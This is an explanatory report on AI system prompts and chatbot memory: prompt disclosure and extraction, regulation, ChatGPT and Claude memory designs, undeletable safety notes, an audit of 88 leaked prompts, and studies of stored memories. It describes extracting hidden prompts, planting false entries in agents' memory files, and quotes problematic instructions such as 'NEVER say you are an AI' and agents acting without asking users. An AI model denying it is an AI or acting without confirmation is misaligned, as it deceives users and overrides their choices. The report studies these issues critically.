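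A published prompt can differ from the one in use without any intent to deceive. Anthropic's text contains a placeholder for the date and time, which software fills in, and the added blocks depend on which features a user has switched on. A company may also be slow to publish. In July 2025 xAI blamed a run of antisemitic answers from Grok on a prompt that included the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this wording had never appeared in xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating its public collection by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when the company deployed it.

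A version history records only the changes a company chooses to post. Willison's collection uses Anthropic's dates for older prompts, so it can't show that Anthropic was using a given text on a given day. Once an outsider starts copying the pages regularly, though, the copies preserve the earlier wording if a company quietly rewrites an old page.

Users can extract text that a company hasn't published by getting the model to repeat its context, but the results vary greatly in reliability. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it said the feature ran on custom instructions written with teachers. Willison asked the model for those instructions in several ways and got the same text each time, which is fairly strong evidence that the text was genuine. An anonymous user's report that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its prompt was much less clear. The refusal might have been deliberate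 or a display fault, and the text another user obtained might have been the ordinary Grok 4's prompt, found through a web search.

A model's behaviour can confirm that hidden text exists without revealing what it contains. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without supplying a system prompt. The model gave the right date, which it could only have got from text added to its context. Another user extracted a longer text that included a default verbosity setting. Willison thought this text was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it.

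Intercepting a request, as Willison did with Claude Code, captures the actual text rather than the model's account of it. So does reading open source code. Both methods miss anything the platform adds after the request reaches its servers, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. Someone who compiles Grok Build and connects it to a model on their own hardware avoids this problem, but few people will do that to find out a chatbot's instructions.

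For a model on a company's servers, the signed records that Chan proposes would give the best evidence, provided they also covered added blocks. If a company wanted to keep a block private, it could sign a digital fingerprint of the text. Outsiders could then see when the block changed, and an auditor who had the text could confirm that it was in use.

### What official rules require

Governments have begun to address system prompts in their rules, but mainly for the benefit of officials and evaluators. Neumann and colleagues searched for policy documents that discuss system prompts substantively and found eight, from the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore. By their account, none requires a company to make its prompt public.

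In the United States, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models built to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor can demonstrate neutrality by disclosing its system prompt to the agency buying the model, but it can also use specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

One clause does mention users. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's output unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor might therefore have a reason to show users an instruction that would otherwise break the rule, but the clause does not create a general duty to publish.

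In December 2025 the White House budget office said that agencies applying the order should at a minimum obtain model, system or data cards, documents that describe a model and its tests. Neumann and colleagues point out that these cards usually leave out the system prompt. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that, at the end of 2025, developers had published agent-specific system cards for only four of 30 leading AI agents.

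An agency may ask for more, depending on how it plans to use a model. The guidance mentions system prompts when it covers the model's development, controls that an organisation adds, and changes made by other vendors, so it allows for the possibility that several companies may have written parts of the context. But its section on evaluations leaves prompts out, and Neumann and colleagues infer that officials expect to learn enough by reading them. An agency could receive the prompt and never test whether the model follows it.

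A government that can inspect a prompt can also press for changes to it. Neumann and colleagues warn that officials could use their buying power to make companies add, weaken or remove safety rules. If a company then used the same prompt everywhere to save effort, the changes would also affect people in other countries. Publishing the prompt would at least let those people see the change, whereas disclosing it to a purchasing agency might not.

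The European Union asks more of companies that sign its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under Measure 7.1, signatories include the system prompt in a report on each of their most advanced models, along with the principles the model should follow, how it should rank instructions and which topics it should refuse. They send the report to the EU's AI Office, and under the Code, evaluation teams should also receive this material.

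Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed the chapter that contains this measure. OpenAI and Google have therefore agreed to give European officials a kind of text that they don't give their users. Meta declined to sign, but the Code is voluntary, so it can try to show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

Measure 7.1 refers only to "the system prompt". According to Neumann and colleagues, the Code doesn't address several layers of instructions from different companies and doesn't require version numbers, change logs or a fresh evaluation when a prompt changes. A signatory could arguably hand over a core prompt and leave out the reminders and tool descriptions.

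The eight documents include no US state laws, but the Future of Life Institute summarises provisions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Those provisions require developers to report serious safety incidents, not to disclose prompts. Britain's public-sector guidance comes closer to helping the people who work with a system. Under it, government projects should document system prompts and make sure that operators understand how the system behaves in different situations.

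### Auditing a text that keeps changing

The prompt an auditor receives may already be out of date. Fable 5's prompt was the latest in its series for 12 weeks. Companies can also rewrite a prompt without releasing a new model, as Anthropic did twice with Claude Opus 4. Several studies that Neumann and colleagues reviewed found that frequent edits make it hard to reconstruct which version was active at a particular time. A regulator that holds only the latest prompt can't supply the earlier version someone needs to investigate a past harmful answer.

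Test results also don't transfer reliably between models or versions of a prompt. The review cites evidence that a prompt's effects vary between models and subject areas, and that small changes in wording or structure can alter them. An audit of Opus 4.7 with its own prompt is therefore weak evidence of how Fable 5 would behave with the same text, and it may not even hold for Opus 4.7 after a minor edit. Repeating every test after every edit would be expensive, so companies have a reason to agree in advance on which changes require a new audit.

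Responsibility is also hard to assign when several companies contribute to the context, since possibly none of them sees all of it. An auditor would need every company's text, the order in which the model read the texts, and a record of who could change each one. Neumann and colleagues conclude that regulation aimed at a single system prompt risks describing the wrong system.

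## What memory controls let users see and change

OpenAI doesn't let people read ChatGPT's system prompt, but it lets them review and correct some of what ChatGPT remembers about them. Anthropic lets people edit Claude's memory too. The two companies rebuilt these features about five weeks apart in the summer of 2026. OpenAI switched from a list of saved facts to a summary that the system keeps rewriting, while Anthropic switched from a summary to separate entries.

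### ChatGPT: from a list to a summary

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list. The model added entries only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalisation at OpenAI, compared this first version to a notebook.

A year later OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to users' past chats. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picked out details from the chat history that might be useful later, so users no longer had to ask ChatGPT to remember them. The Axios reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has remembered ever since that the reporter doesn't care for them. Users could easily have missed the change. Willison (2025) wrote in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*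 that the closest thing to an official announcement seemed to be a tweet.

In June 2026 OpenAI rebuilt dreaming to work without the list. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives staleness, correctness and scale as the reasons. Saved entries went out of date, and the old system did not revise them. In one of its examples, a user back home in California asks for take-out that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore. The new system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of its previous level, which made it practical to offer them the feature.

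The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports OpenAI's test scores for the 2024 list, the 2025 combination of list and dreaming, and the 2026 system. ChatGPT recalled relevant facts about the user in 41.5 percent of cases with the list alone, 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in 2026. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent. On questions whose right answer changes over time, its score rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent.

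These large gains support OpenAI's complaint about the old list. They are weaker evidence that summaries are better than lists in general, because OpenAI compared its new system with a list that nobody maintained rather than one that software keeps up to date. The tests also measured how well ChatGPT used the information it had, not whether users could find and fix mistakes.

Users can read the summary under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. They can highlight a passage and correct it, add information, or tell ChatGPT which subjects to raise and when. OpenAI suggests asking the model for more detail, but the model's account of its own memory is only second-hand evidence. Some users can also switch back to the old list, which OpenAI now labels "legacy".

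On its help page, OpenAI concedes several limits to these controls:

- The summary can leave out minor details, material whose sources ChatGPT doesn't show one by one, and anything "unsuitable for the summary", a phrase OpenAI doesn't explain.
- The list of sources under a reply may be incomplete, and "Don't mention this again" leaves the original chat, file or email in place.
- Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may learn from them again if the user turns it back on.
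- Turning memory off also leaves in place "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations".

Memory can also affect an answer indirectly, because ChatGPT may use remembered details to write its web searches. If Dana's assistant did this, the name it remembered for her blood pressure drug could determine which pages it retrieved about ibuprofen. That would probably help her, but only if the name was right.

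### Claude: from a summary to separate entries

Anthropic introduced memory for workplace plans in September 2025, for individual subscribers that October and November, and for free users in March 2026. In this first version, Claude summarized a user's chats and updated the summary every 24 hours. Users could read the summary and ask Claude to change it.

On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced the daily summary with categorised entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. Since 25 August the settings page has listed them under "Topics" as short files that users can open, edit or delete individually. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* emphasises how quickly the new memory updates. If someone mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation starts from the new date.

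OpenAI and Anthropic both promise more up-to-date memory, and a platform can provide it while keeping separate entries. Anthropic's announcement has no test scores to compare with OpenAI's, so it doesn't show which system remembers better.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* tells users they can see "exactly what Claude remembers", whereas OpenAI warns that its summary may be incomplete. Claude users still have to trust Anthropic that the list is complete. The list also doesn't show the rules Claude uses to decide what to save, such as the extracted instruction that lets it store the name of a person's bank.

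Anthropic's redesign also took away some control. Under the old system, deleting a conversation removed its contents from the summary, usually within a day. Now, entries remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from, and Claude can still use them until the user deletes them separately. Anthropic expected the changeover to lose some memories. Until 9 September, users could export their old memory and paste it back into Claude, marking anything it seemed to have forgotten.

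The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* objects that saving memories during a chat removes the pause at the end, when a user might have decided not to keep any of it. The August update also gave Claude's chat app and the Cowork agent a single memory. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) points out that users can't keep memory on in chat without letting Cowork use it. A person who tells Claude about a dispute with a manager might reasonably not want the agent that drafts updates for that manager to know about it.

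At work, the employer has some control too. An organisation's owners can't use the settings to view or edit an employee's entries, but Anthropic says administrators can export all memory data. If an owner turns memory off, Anthropic permanently deletes everyone's entries.

Anthropic also limits what Claude can save. By default, Claude doesn't store information about health, race, religion, politics or gender identity. Users can turn these topics on, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves something about one of them. Even if the user asks, Claude doesn't save some information, including government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status.

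Leaving sensitive topics out of memory by default protects people who would never open the settings, but it can also leave out useful facts. With Claude's default settings, Dana's prescription wouldn't be in memory when she asked about ibuprofen, although it is the fact that matters most to the answer. She would have to name the drug each time or turn on sensitive topics.

### What a summary leaves out

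The complaints about ChatGPT's summary came mainly from people who had worked hard on their lists of saved memories. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, Deltarune argued that a generated summary can't preserve exceptions, priorities and exact wording as reliably as entries the user chose to save. Another participant, who had saved working rules such as how to patch a draft without rewriting it, found ChatGPT more flattering and harder to correct since the change.

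A third participant said saved entries might record someone's medication, supplements, follow-up dates and safety considerations, which a summary could reduce to "the user has insomnia and uses sleep medication". The summary would be true, but the lost details might be the ones that make a suggestion dangerous. This participant also worried about important facts the user hasn't mentioned recently. A system that favours recent material might drop an allergy, for example.

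OpenAI's representative replied that the summary isn't meant to replace saved memories. Elsewhere, OpenAI advises people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT to always remember. This amounts to accepting part of the complaint, though calling saved memories "legacy" gives users little confidence that they will last. Users in the thread describe real ways summaries can fail, but their complaints are weak evidence of how often this happens.

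Summaries are easier to read than long lists, though these users had less reason to value that because they knew their lists well. After two years of daily use, a list might contain hundreds of entries, some of them repetitive or contradictory. Many people would never read it, but they might read a page of prose. The summary in OpenAI's design is therefore a reasonable first view, but users can't go from it to all the underlying material.

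This is more serious when the system infers things about the user. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that a user can spot and delete a fact they stated wrongly within seconds, while a wrong assumption by the system is much harder to see and may affect every later answer. Lists can contain wrong assumptions too, but each has its own line, which the user can challenge. In a summary, a wrong assumption may have contributed to a sentence that looks correct.

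The two designs can be combined. One forum participant asked for a way to pin exact memories so that the system couldn't rewrite or merge them, with summaries covering everything else. Pinning would suit an allergy or a prescription, where the wording matters, and automatic summaries could keep track of travel plans.

### Agents that keep memory in files

Some agents store their memory in ordinary text files. Reece (2026) noted that Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, use many Markdown files, and called this "fairly transparent".

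When an agent keeps its memory in files on the user's computer, the user can search for every mention of a drug, correct an entry, save a copy, and compare this week's memory with last week's, all without a settings page from the company. But users need to know where the files are, and the files show only what the agent has stored, not which parts the software put into the context for a particular reply. Other programs with access to the folder can also change the files, so an attacker could plant an entry.

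Claude's topics are also files, but Anthropic stores them and restricts what they can contain. A user can rewrite an entry about a project but can't add an immigration status. A user editing a plain text file could add anything, including a false claim to be a hospital pharmacist.

### Removing one health fact from ChatGPT

Suppose Dana wants ChatGPT to stop using the fact that she takes lisinopril. She has mentioned the drug in several chats, uploaded a letter from her clinic and connected her Gmail account, which contains messages from her pharmacy. She also uses Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, which keeps memories of the pages she visits. The table combines OpenAI's instructions for all of these sources.

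| Where the fact may be | What Dana has to do | What remains, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Delete the item, not just choose "Don't mention this again" | The change takes time to spread; OpenAI gives no figure |
| Saved memories | Delete the entry | OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days |
| Chats, including archived ones | Find and delete each chat that mentions the drug | Any saved memory made from the chat |
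| Custom instructions | Edit the text, if she mentioned the drug there | Earlier chats in which ChatGPT used it |
| Files in her ChatGPT library | Delete the clinic's letter | Earlier chats about the letter |
| Gmail | Disconnect the account | Earlier chats that used her emails |
| Atlas browser memories | Delete the browsing history behind them | Summaries of web pages, which OpenAI deletes within 7 days |

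The order of these steps matters because ChatGPT may learn about the drug again from Dana's chat history if she deletes the saved memory but leaves the chats. The list of sources under a reply can help her find the right chats, but it may be incomplete. She would also lose everything else in the chats she deletes, and disconnecting Gmail to hide one prescription would stop ChatGPT from using the rest of her email.

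She also has quicker but cruder options. If her account has the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, she could turn it off, and OpenAI would schedule the information ChatGPT had drawn from them for deletion within 30 days. The chats and saved memories would stay. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information shown in the summary, but not the chats. For a single question, she could open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized", which keeps her memories out of that conversation without deleting them.

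In Claude, the fact would be in memory only if Dana had turned on sensitive topics. She could then delete the entry or turn the setting off, which removes every sensitive item already saved. If she had discussed the drug inside a project, she would also need to check that project's separate memory. On a paid plan, Claude can also search old chats, so she would have to delete the chats that mention lisinopril or turn off the search. She would still have fewer places to check than in ChatGPT, partly because Anthropic keeps health out of memory by default.

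OpenAI is more cautious with hospitals. It turns the newer memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and its contract for protected patient information doesn't cover the feature. It tells customers who turn it on not to enter such information while using it.

### Safety notes that users can't switch off

The safety uses that continue when a user turns memory off include what OpenAI calls safety summaries. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these as short, factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. They currently concern suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create them and how long ChatGPT should take them into account.

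OpenAI states that even in a temporary chat, ChatGPT may use information from earlier conversations for limited safety and security purposes. Neither the announcement nor the memory help page describes a way for users to read, correct or delete a safety summary.

The notes address a weakness in treating each conversation separately. A man might say in one chat that he wants to hurt his former partner, then ask in a new chat the next day how to find out where somebody works. The second request looks harmless on its own. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 52 percent in cases of harm to others and 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. It also built the test conversations to be difficult, so they are a poor guide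 to how often the notes help in ordinary use.

The best reason to deny users a delete button is that the people for whom the notes matter most would often press it. The man in the example could remove the safeguard in a few seconds. A person who felt suicidal might do the same and regret it later. There is also some reason to hide the notes in the app. Users who could see them could experiment until no note appeared, and an abusive partner who picked up an unlocked phone could learn that its owner had talked about suicide.

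But the notes can be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A note could misdescribe the work of a crime novelist or a nurse on a psychiatric ward, who would then get evasive answers without knowing why. OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between everyday replies with and without the notes, which is reassuring about most users but is little evidence about the few whom a note wrongly describes.

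Letting users dispute a note, but not erase it, would help them. ChatGPT could tell a user that an earlier conversation had made it more cautious, and attach the user's explanation to the note. Some users would lie, as the false pharmacist does, but the model could still weigh the original note against the explanation. OpenAI could also publish how long it keeps the notes. This would do little to help people evade them, since a determined user can already open a new account.

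It is therefore defensible to prevent users from deleting notes about suicide and violence, as long as the notes expire. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where the case for preventing deletion is weaker. Many people discuss pathogens or malware at work every day, so there would be many more chances for the system to misclassify ordinary work as a threat, and a right to dispute its notes would matter more.

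### What European law adds

People in the European Union have rights over a chatbot's memory regardless of what settings the company offers. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected "without undue delay".

The right of access covers more than ChatGPT's memory page shows. In a 2023 case about an Austrian credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the copy a person receives must faithfully reproduce all of their data, and that a general description isn't enough. On that reading, a summary that may omit details can't by itself answer an access request, so Dana could ask for the notes underneath it.

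The notes a chatbot keeps about a user can include traits it inferred. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, that personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person, such as an examiner's comments on an exam script. A chatbot's note that a user seems anxious about their health would fit that description, even if the user never said so.

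Correcting an inference can be harder than seeing it. If ChatGPT had concluded from Dana's tablets that she'd had a heart attack, the note would be false and she could demand a correction. But "anxious about her health" is a judgement, and OpenAI might answer that the note accurately records the impression she gave. The court said in Nowak's case that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so a candidate can't use the right to correction to change wrong answers after an exam. Dana has a better argument than the candidate had, because a note meant to personalise future replies is supposed to describe her as she is now. Under Article 16, people can also complete incomplete data by adding a statement, similar to the explanation that could accompany a disputed safety note.

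The right of access should in principle also cover OpenAI's safety summaries, because they are notes about identifiable people. To refuse access, OpenAI would need an exception, such as the one that protects the rights and freedoms of others. A request could still fail because a company normally has a month to respond, and two more if the request is complex. By then, the safety note may have expired and the system may have rewritten the rest of the memory.

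## What audits of real prompts and stored memories found

Company documents only describe what should be in the context. To study the actual text, researchers have collected leaked system prompts and asked ChatGPT users to donate the records that European law entitles them to.

### How researchers scored 88 system prompts

An audit published in July 2026 examined system prompts from 88 commercial AI products, including 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants. The rest were agents, search tools and specialised apps. The auditors divided each prompt into short passages, usually single sentences, and scored them on eight dimensions, including truthfulness, privacy, user agency and fairness. A passage scores +1 if it protects users and −1 if it works against them. For example, on openness about being an AI, "I am Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic" scores +1 and "NEVER say you are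 an AI" scores −1.

The auditors didn't score instructions that define what a product does. For example, an instruction to store preferences with the memory tool gets no score, but an added clause against storing sensitive information does. This rule avoids treating every feature as an ethical choice, but it could also hide a conflict of interest, because recommending the company's own goods might count as a shopping assistant's basic function.

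Claude Opus 4.6 proposed passages and labels, erring on the side of including too many. Six trained annotators removed the weak candidates, and three experts chose the final labels. A passage counted as problematic only if all three agreed, because a false accusation could damage a product's reputation.

Before the main labelling, the six annotators all labelled the same 20 randomly chosen passages and reached an average pairwise agreement of 0.933, where 1 is perfect. The test was very small, and because problematic instructions are rare, the passages probably contained few of them. Each annotator then worked on different prompts, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on the labels in the final data.

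The researchers report auditing 3,249 instructions. Their final dataset has 1,818 distinct passages with 2,420 labels, since one passage can bear on several dimensions. Only 74 of the labels mark a passage as problematic, but those passages appear in 34 of the 88 products (38.6 percent). All but one of the products (98.9 percent) had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9 percent) had one for each of the eight dimensions, and 14 of those were general chatbots.

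The most common problems involved user agency, found in 18.2 percent of products, followed by truthfulness, at 14.8 percent. Many of the user agency cases were instructions telling coding assistants and agents to carry out a plan without asking the user to confirm it. Some programmers want that, and it is very different from promoting a partner pharmacy's painkillers to Dana. The audit supports the claim that hidden prompts contain instructions that work against users, but the 38.6 percent figure is not an estimate of how many products steer their users for profit.

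Requiring all three experts to agree lowers the figure. The experts set aside 29 passages from 15 products as risky but not clearly problematic. These included instructions to the model such as "Never end or suggest ending the conversation" and "GO WILD with mimicking a human being". The experts also put in this category instructions that let users override the model's default behaviour. They accepted that such instructions respect users' autonomy, but worried that users could switch off protections against harm.

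### Differences between companies and over time

Anthropic had the best averages, with 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product. Amazon averaged 42.0 protective labels and the coding assistant company Cline averaged 39.5, and both had few problematic ones. Venice was the only company with more problematic labels (3.0) than protective ones (2.0). GitHub and Cursor had moderate numbers of protective labels but were among the companies with the most problematic ones, which the auditors attribute to coding assistants acting without asking.

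These counts favour companies that write long prompts. A company that trains a model to respect privacy, and so doesn't need to mention it in the prompt, gets no credit for it. The products with the worst balance all had prompts of less than 4 kilobytes. They had too few protective instructions to outweigh the problematic ones, even though the number of problematic ones wasn't unusually high.

Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000. The average number of protective labels rose from 15.0 to 38.4, which the auditors take as a sign that developers are paying more attention to protecting users. But protective labels per 1,000 characters fell from about 1.7 to less than 1.3, so most of the added text was about something other than protecting users.

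The share of products with at least one problematic instruction peaked at 67 percent in the first quarter of 2025, fell to 19 percent by the third and rose to 29 percent in the fourth. Each period covers a small, different set of products, so part of the change may come from which prompts happened to leak. Comparing versions of the same chatbot avoids this problem.

| Chatbot series | Protective labels, first to last version | Problematic labels |
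|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 to 81 | Near zero throughout |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 Thinking | 25 to 83 | Near zero throughout |
| Grok-1 to Grok-4.2 | 5 to 21 | 4 in Grok-1, 6 in Grok-2, none in Grok-4, 2 in Grok-4.2 |

Anthropic publishes its chat prompts and OpenAI doesn't, but their scores are almost the same. xAI has also published prompts, and Grok has far fewer protective instructions than either. In this small comparison, whether a company published its prompts was a poor predictor of how good they were for users.

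### What a leaked sample can show

The auditors took the prompts from six public collections on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some of the prompts had leaked, and companies had disclosed others. The people who run the collections said they extract each prompt several times in separate chats to make sure the model isn't inventing it. The auditors then searched the other collections for the same 88 products and found 50 of them. For 22 of those, the texts overlapped by more than 70 percent, and eight were almost identical.

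A close match between two collections' copies of a prompt is good evidence that the prompt is genuine, unless one collection copied from the other. Genuine copies can also match poorly, because companies revise their prompts and some collectors save more of the context than others. The auditors' copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters, while another collection's has 237,000 because it includes the full tool descriptions. The longer copy consists largely of added blocks, and more than half of its text was outside the audit.

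Leaked prompts can show that a particular instruction existed, but not how common such instructions are across the industry, because collections are more likely to include prompts that are easy to extract or that belong to products with technically minded users. The 38.6 percent figure could be too low if companies with something to hide guard their prompts better, or too high if careless companies write worse prompts and also leak more of them. The audit also didn't test whether the models followed the instructions.

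### Confidential audits compared with publication

The researchers designed their method for third-party auditors and want independent oversight of system prompts. If companies gave auditors their prompts in confidence, the auditors would no longer depend on leaks. They could check the version in use, including the added blocks, and cover products whose prompts have never leaked. They could publish scores without revealing the wording of any safety rule.

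However, a score is a poor substitute for the text. An instruction to skip a confirmation and an instruction to deny being an AI both score −1, although most users would consider the denial much worse. Experts also disagree about borderline cases. A person worried about a lonely relative would want to know that a chatbot is instructed never to end a conversation, but that instruction was one of the 29 the experts left out of the main results. Companies that knew the eight dimensions could also raise their scores by adding protective sentences that made no difference to the model's behaviour.

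An auditor could keep a prompt's safety rules confidential and publish every instruction that the experts judged problematic. The case for secrecy is strongest for the wording of safety rules, while users have most reason to want to see the problematic instructions. An attacker would gain nothing from reading a problematic instruction such as "NEVER say you are an AI". If an instruction weakens the model's safeguards, the auditor would need to give the company time to fix it before publishing it.

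### The same fact in two places

An audit of the text can't predict how a model will respond to it. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model treats a fact about the user differently depending on where it appears in the context. They used six models released in 2024 by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 50 demographic labels, such as socialist, Christian or person with a chronic illness. They put the label either in the system prompt, as a description of the user, or at the start of the user's message, after "I am". They then asked the models to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups.

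A program rated how negative each description was. For each group, such as centrists, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions that any audience received. If a model described centrists the same way to every audience, the gap would be zero. The researchers averaged the gaps across all 50 groups and compared the two placements.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average gap was 0.335 larger when the label was in the system prompt. Rating programs of this kind usually give scores between 0 and 1, so that would be about a third of the range. The difference was 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Among the smaller models, it ranged from 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −0.003, practically zero, for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt said that the user was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When the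 user said this instead, it wrote that centrists draw on ideas from both left and right.

However, the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained no such request. That instruction might well lead a model to describe centrists as a socialist would, wherever it appeared. The experiment can't separate the effect of placement from the effect of the extra sentence.

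The combination is still realistic, because a platform can insert a user's memory together with instructions on how to use it. If Dana's memory said that she was a socialist, she could read that entry and find it accurate. She would not see an added instruction to answer as a socialist would expect, and that instruction might change the answers she gets more than the entry does.

Neumann and colleagues also gave the models 40 scenarios in which they had to rank four candidates for something scarce, such as a loan or an organ transplant. The user's identity had no bearing on who should come first. In five of the six models, stating that identity in the system prompt changed the rankings more than stating it in the user's message. In one transplant case, when the system prompt said that the user was Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third candidates and began imitating Black vernacular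 speech. But when the researchers only hinted at the identity through habits and values, the larger models' rankings changed more if the hints were in the user's message. The rankings are therefore weaker evidence of a special influence of the system prompt than the descriptions are.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as ways of telling a model who the user is, with the names and labels written like memory entries. The conclusions depend on which cue researchers use. This is another reason for caution about the figure of 0.335, which applies to one older model and one way of phrasing the information.

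*Recalling Too Well* (2026) provides more recent evidence that stored information changes answers. When models that had first got a question wrong were given access to a memory containing correct information, they switched to the right answer on 72 to 87 percent of moral questions and 38 to 43 percent of science questions. Wrong beliefs in memory pulled the models towards wrong answers through the same mechanism, so it matters a good deal what a platform stores and whether it is true.

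### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. Of the 80 people in the study, 65 had stored memories, with an average of about 32 each. The entries came from a larger collection described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), for which researchers recruited paid volunteers through the website Prolific. The volunteers used their right of access under the GDPR to get their data from OpenAI, then donated their conversations.

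These were heavy users, each with at least 100 conversations and at least 90 days of ChatGPT use. Nearly three quarters were men, and almost all lived in the United States or Europe. Casual users probably have fewer memories, and people with very private chat histories may have been less willing to donate them. The entries also come from ChatGPT's older itemised memory, which OpenAI has since replaced with a summary for most purposes.

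The donated records show each time ChatGPT updated its memory, so the researchers could find the user's message just before each update. They searched those messages for words and phrases that signal a request, such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". The search detected an explicit request before only 84 of the 2,050 memory entries, or 4 percent.

The true share of requested memories could be higher than 4 percent, because a keyword search can miss requests. "From now on, call me Sam" contains none of the researchers' keywords, and a request made two messages earlier wouldn't count. The keywords are also all English, while 30 of the 65 people with memories wrote mainly in other languages.

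Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a broader search and got almost the same result. They studied 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, excluding only those who had written ten messages or fewer. They searched for keywords in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, including misspellings, and more than 95 percent of the memory entries still had no explicit request behind them. Both searches could miss requests in unusual wording, but even if people had made five times as many requests as Dash and colleagues detected, 80 percent of the memories would have been saved without one.

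Zaman and Hoque describe these memories as created without users' consent, but the records show only that the software started the process, not whether users minded. OpenAI's help page said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, and the app could show the notice "Updated saved memory" when it did. Some users will have seen the notice and been happy with it.

The result is still a strong reason to let users inspect their memory. These users had dictated very few of the entries, and the search detected no requests from 40 of the 65, so they may not have known even roughly what the list contained.

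### How personal the memories are

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the entries, and two of the researchers labelled samples by hand to check its accuracy. The table gives the results for three of the labels.

| Label | Share of entries | Agreement between the two people | Agreement between people and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 88% | 74% |
| Psychological content | 52% | 96% | 93% |
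| Stated or paraphrased from the user's words | 77% | 99% | 93.7% |

The personal data label is the least reliable. If people would apply it to 28 percent of entries, a program that never applied it would agree with them 72 percent of the time, so 74 percent agreement is only slightly better. The label is also narrower than the GDPR's definition, under which almost anything in a memory linked to a person's account is likely to be personal data. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4o gave a language preference as an example of information that isn't personal. The 28 percent is better read as the rough share of entries with obvious identifying details, such as names, or facts about someone's finances or social life.

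About 7 percent of the 2,050 entries, or roughly 144, contained data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health, and 35 percent of participants had health information in their stored memories. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details unless the user explicitly asked. Even if all 84 detected requests to remember something had concerned sensitive information, about 60 sensitive entries would remain unexplained. The labels are too unreliable for an exact count, but this is fair evidence that the training didn't always work.

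The labels for psychological content were much more consistent, but the category is very broad. It covers emotions, beliefs, intentions and desires, and desires include ordinary preferences and goals. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, while 14 percent recorded an emotion. One entry recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user wanted to work on self-regulation. A stranger could learn a lot from such entries, but the 52 percent also includes entries that record little more than what somebody likes.

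### How accurate the memories are

Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of the memories are directly grounded in what users had said, but this figure measures shared words. On average, 84 percent of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's recorded history, which included earlier memories. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47 percent. A long history will contain most everyday words whether or not it supports the memory, and a memory that repeated a mistake from an earlier one would still score well.

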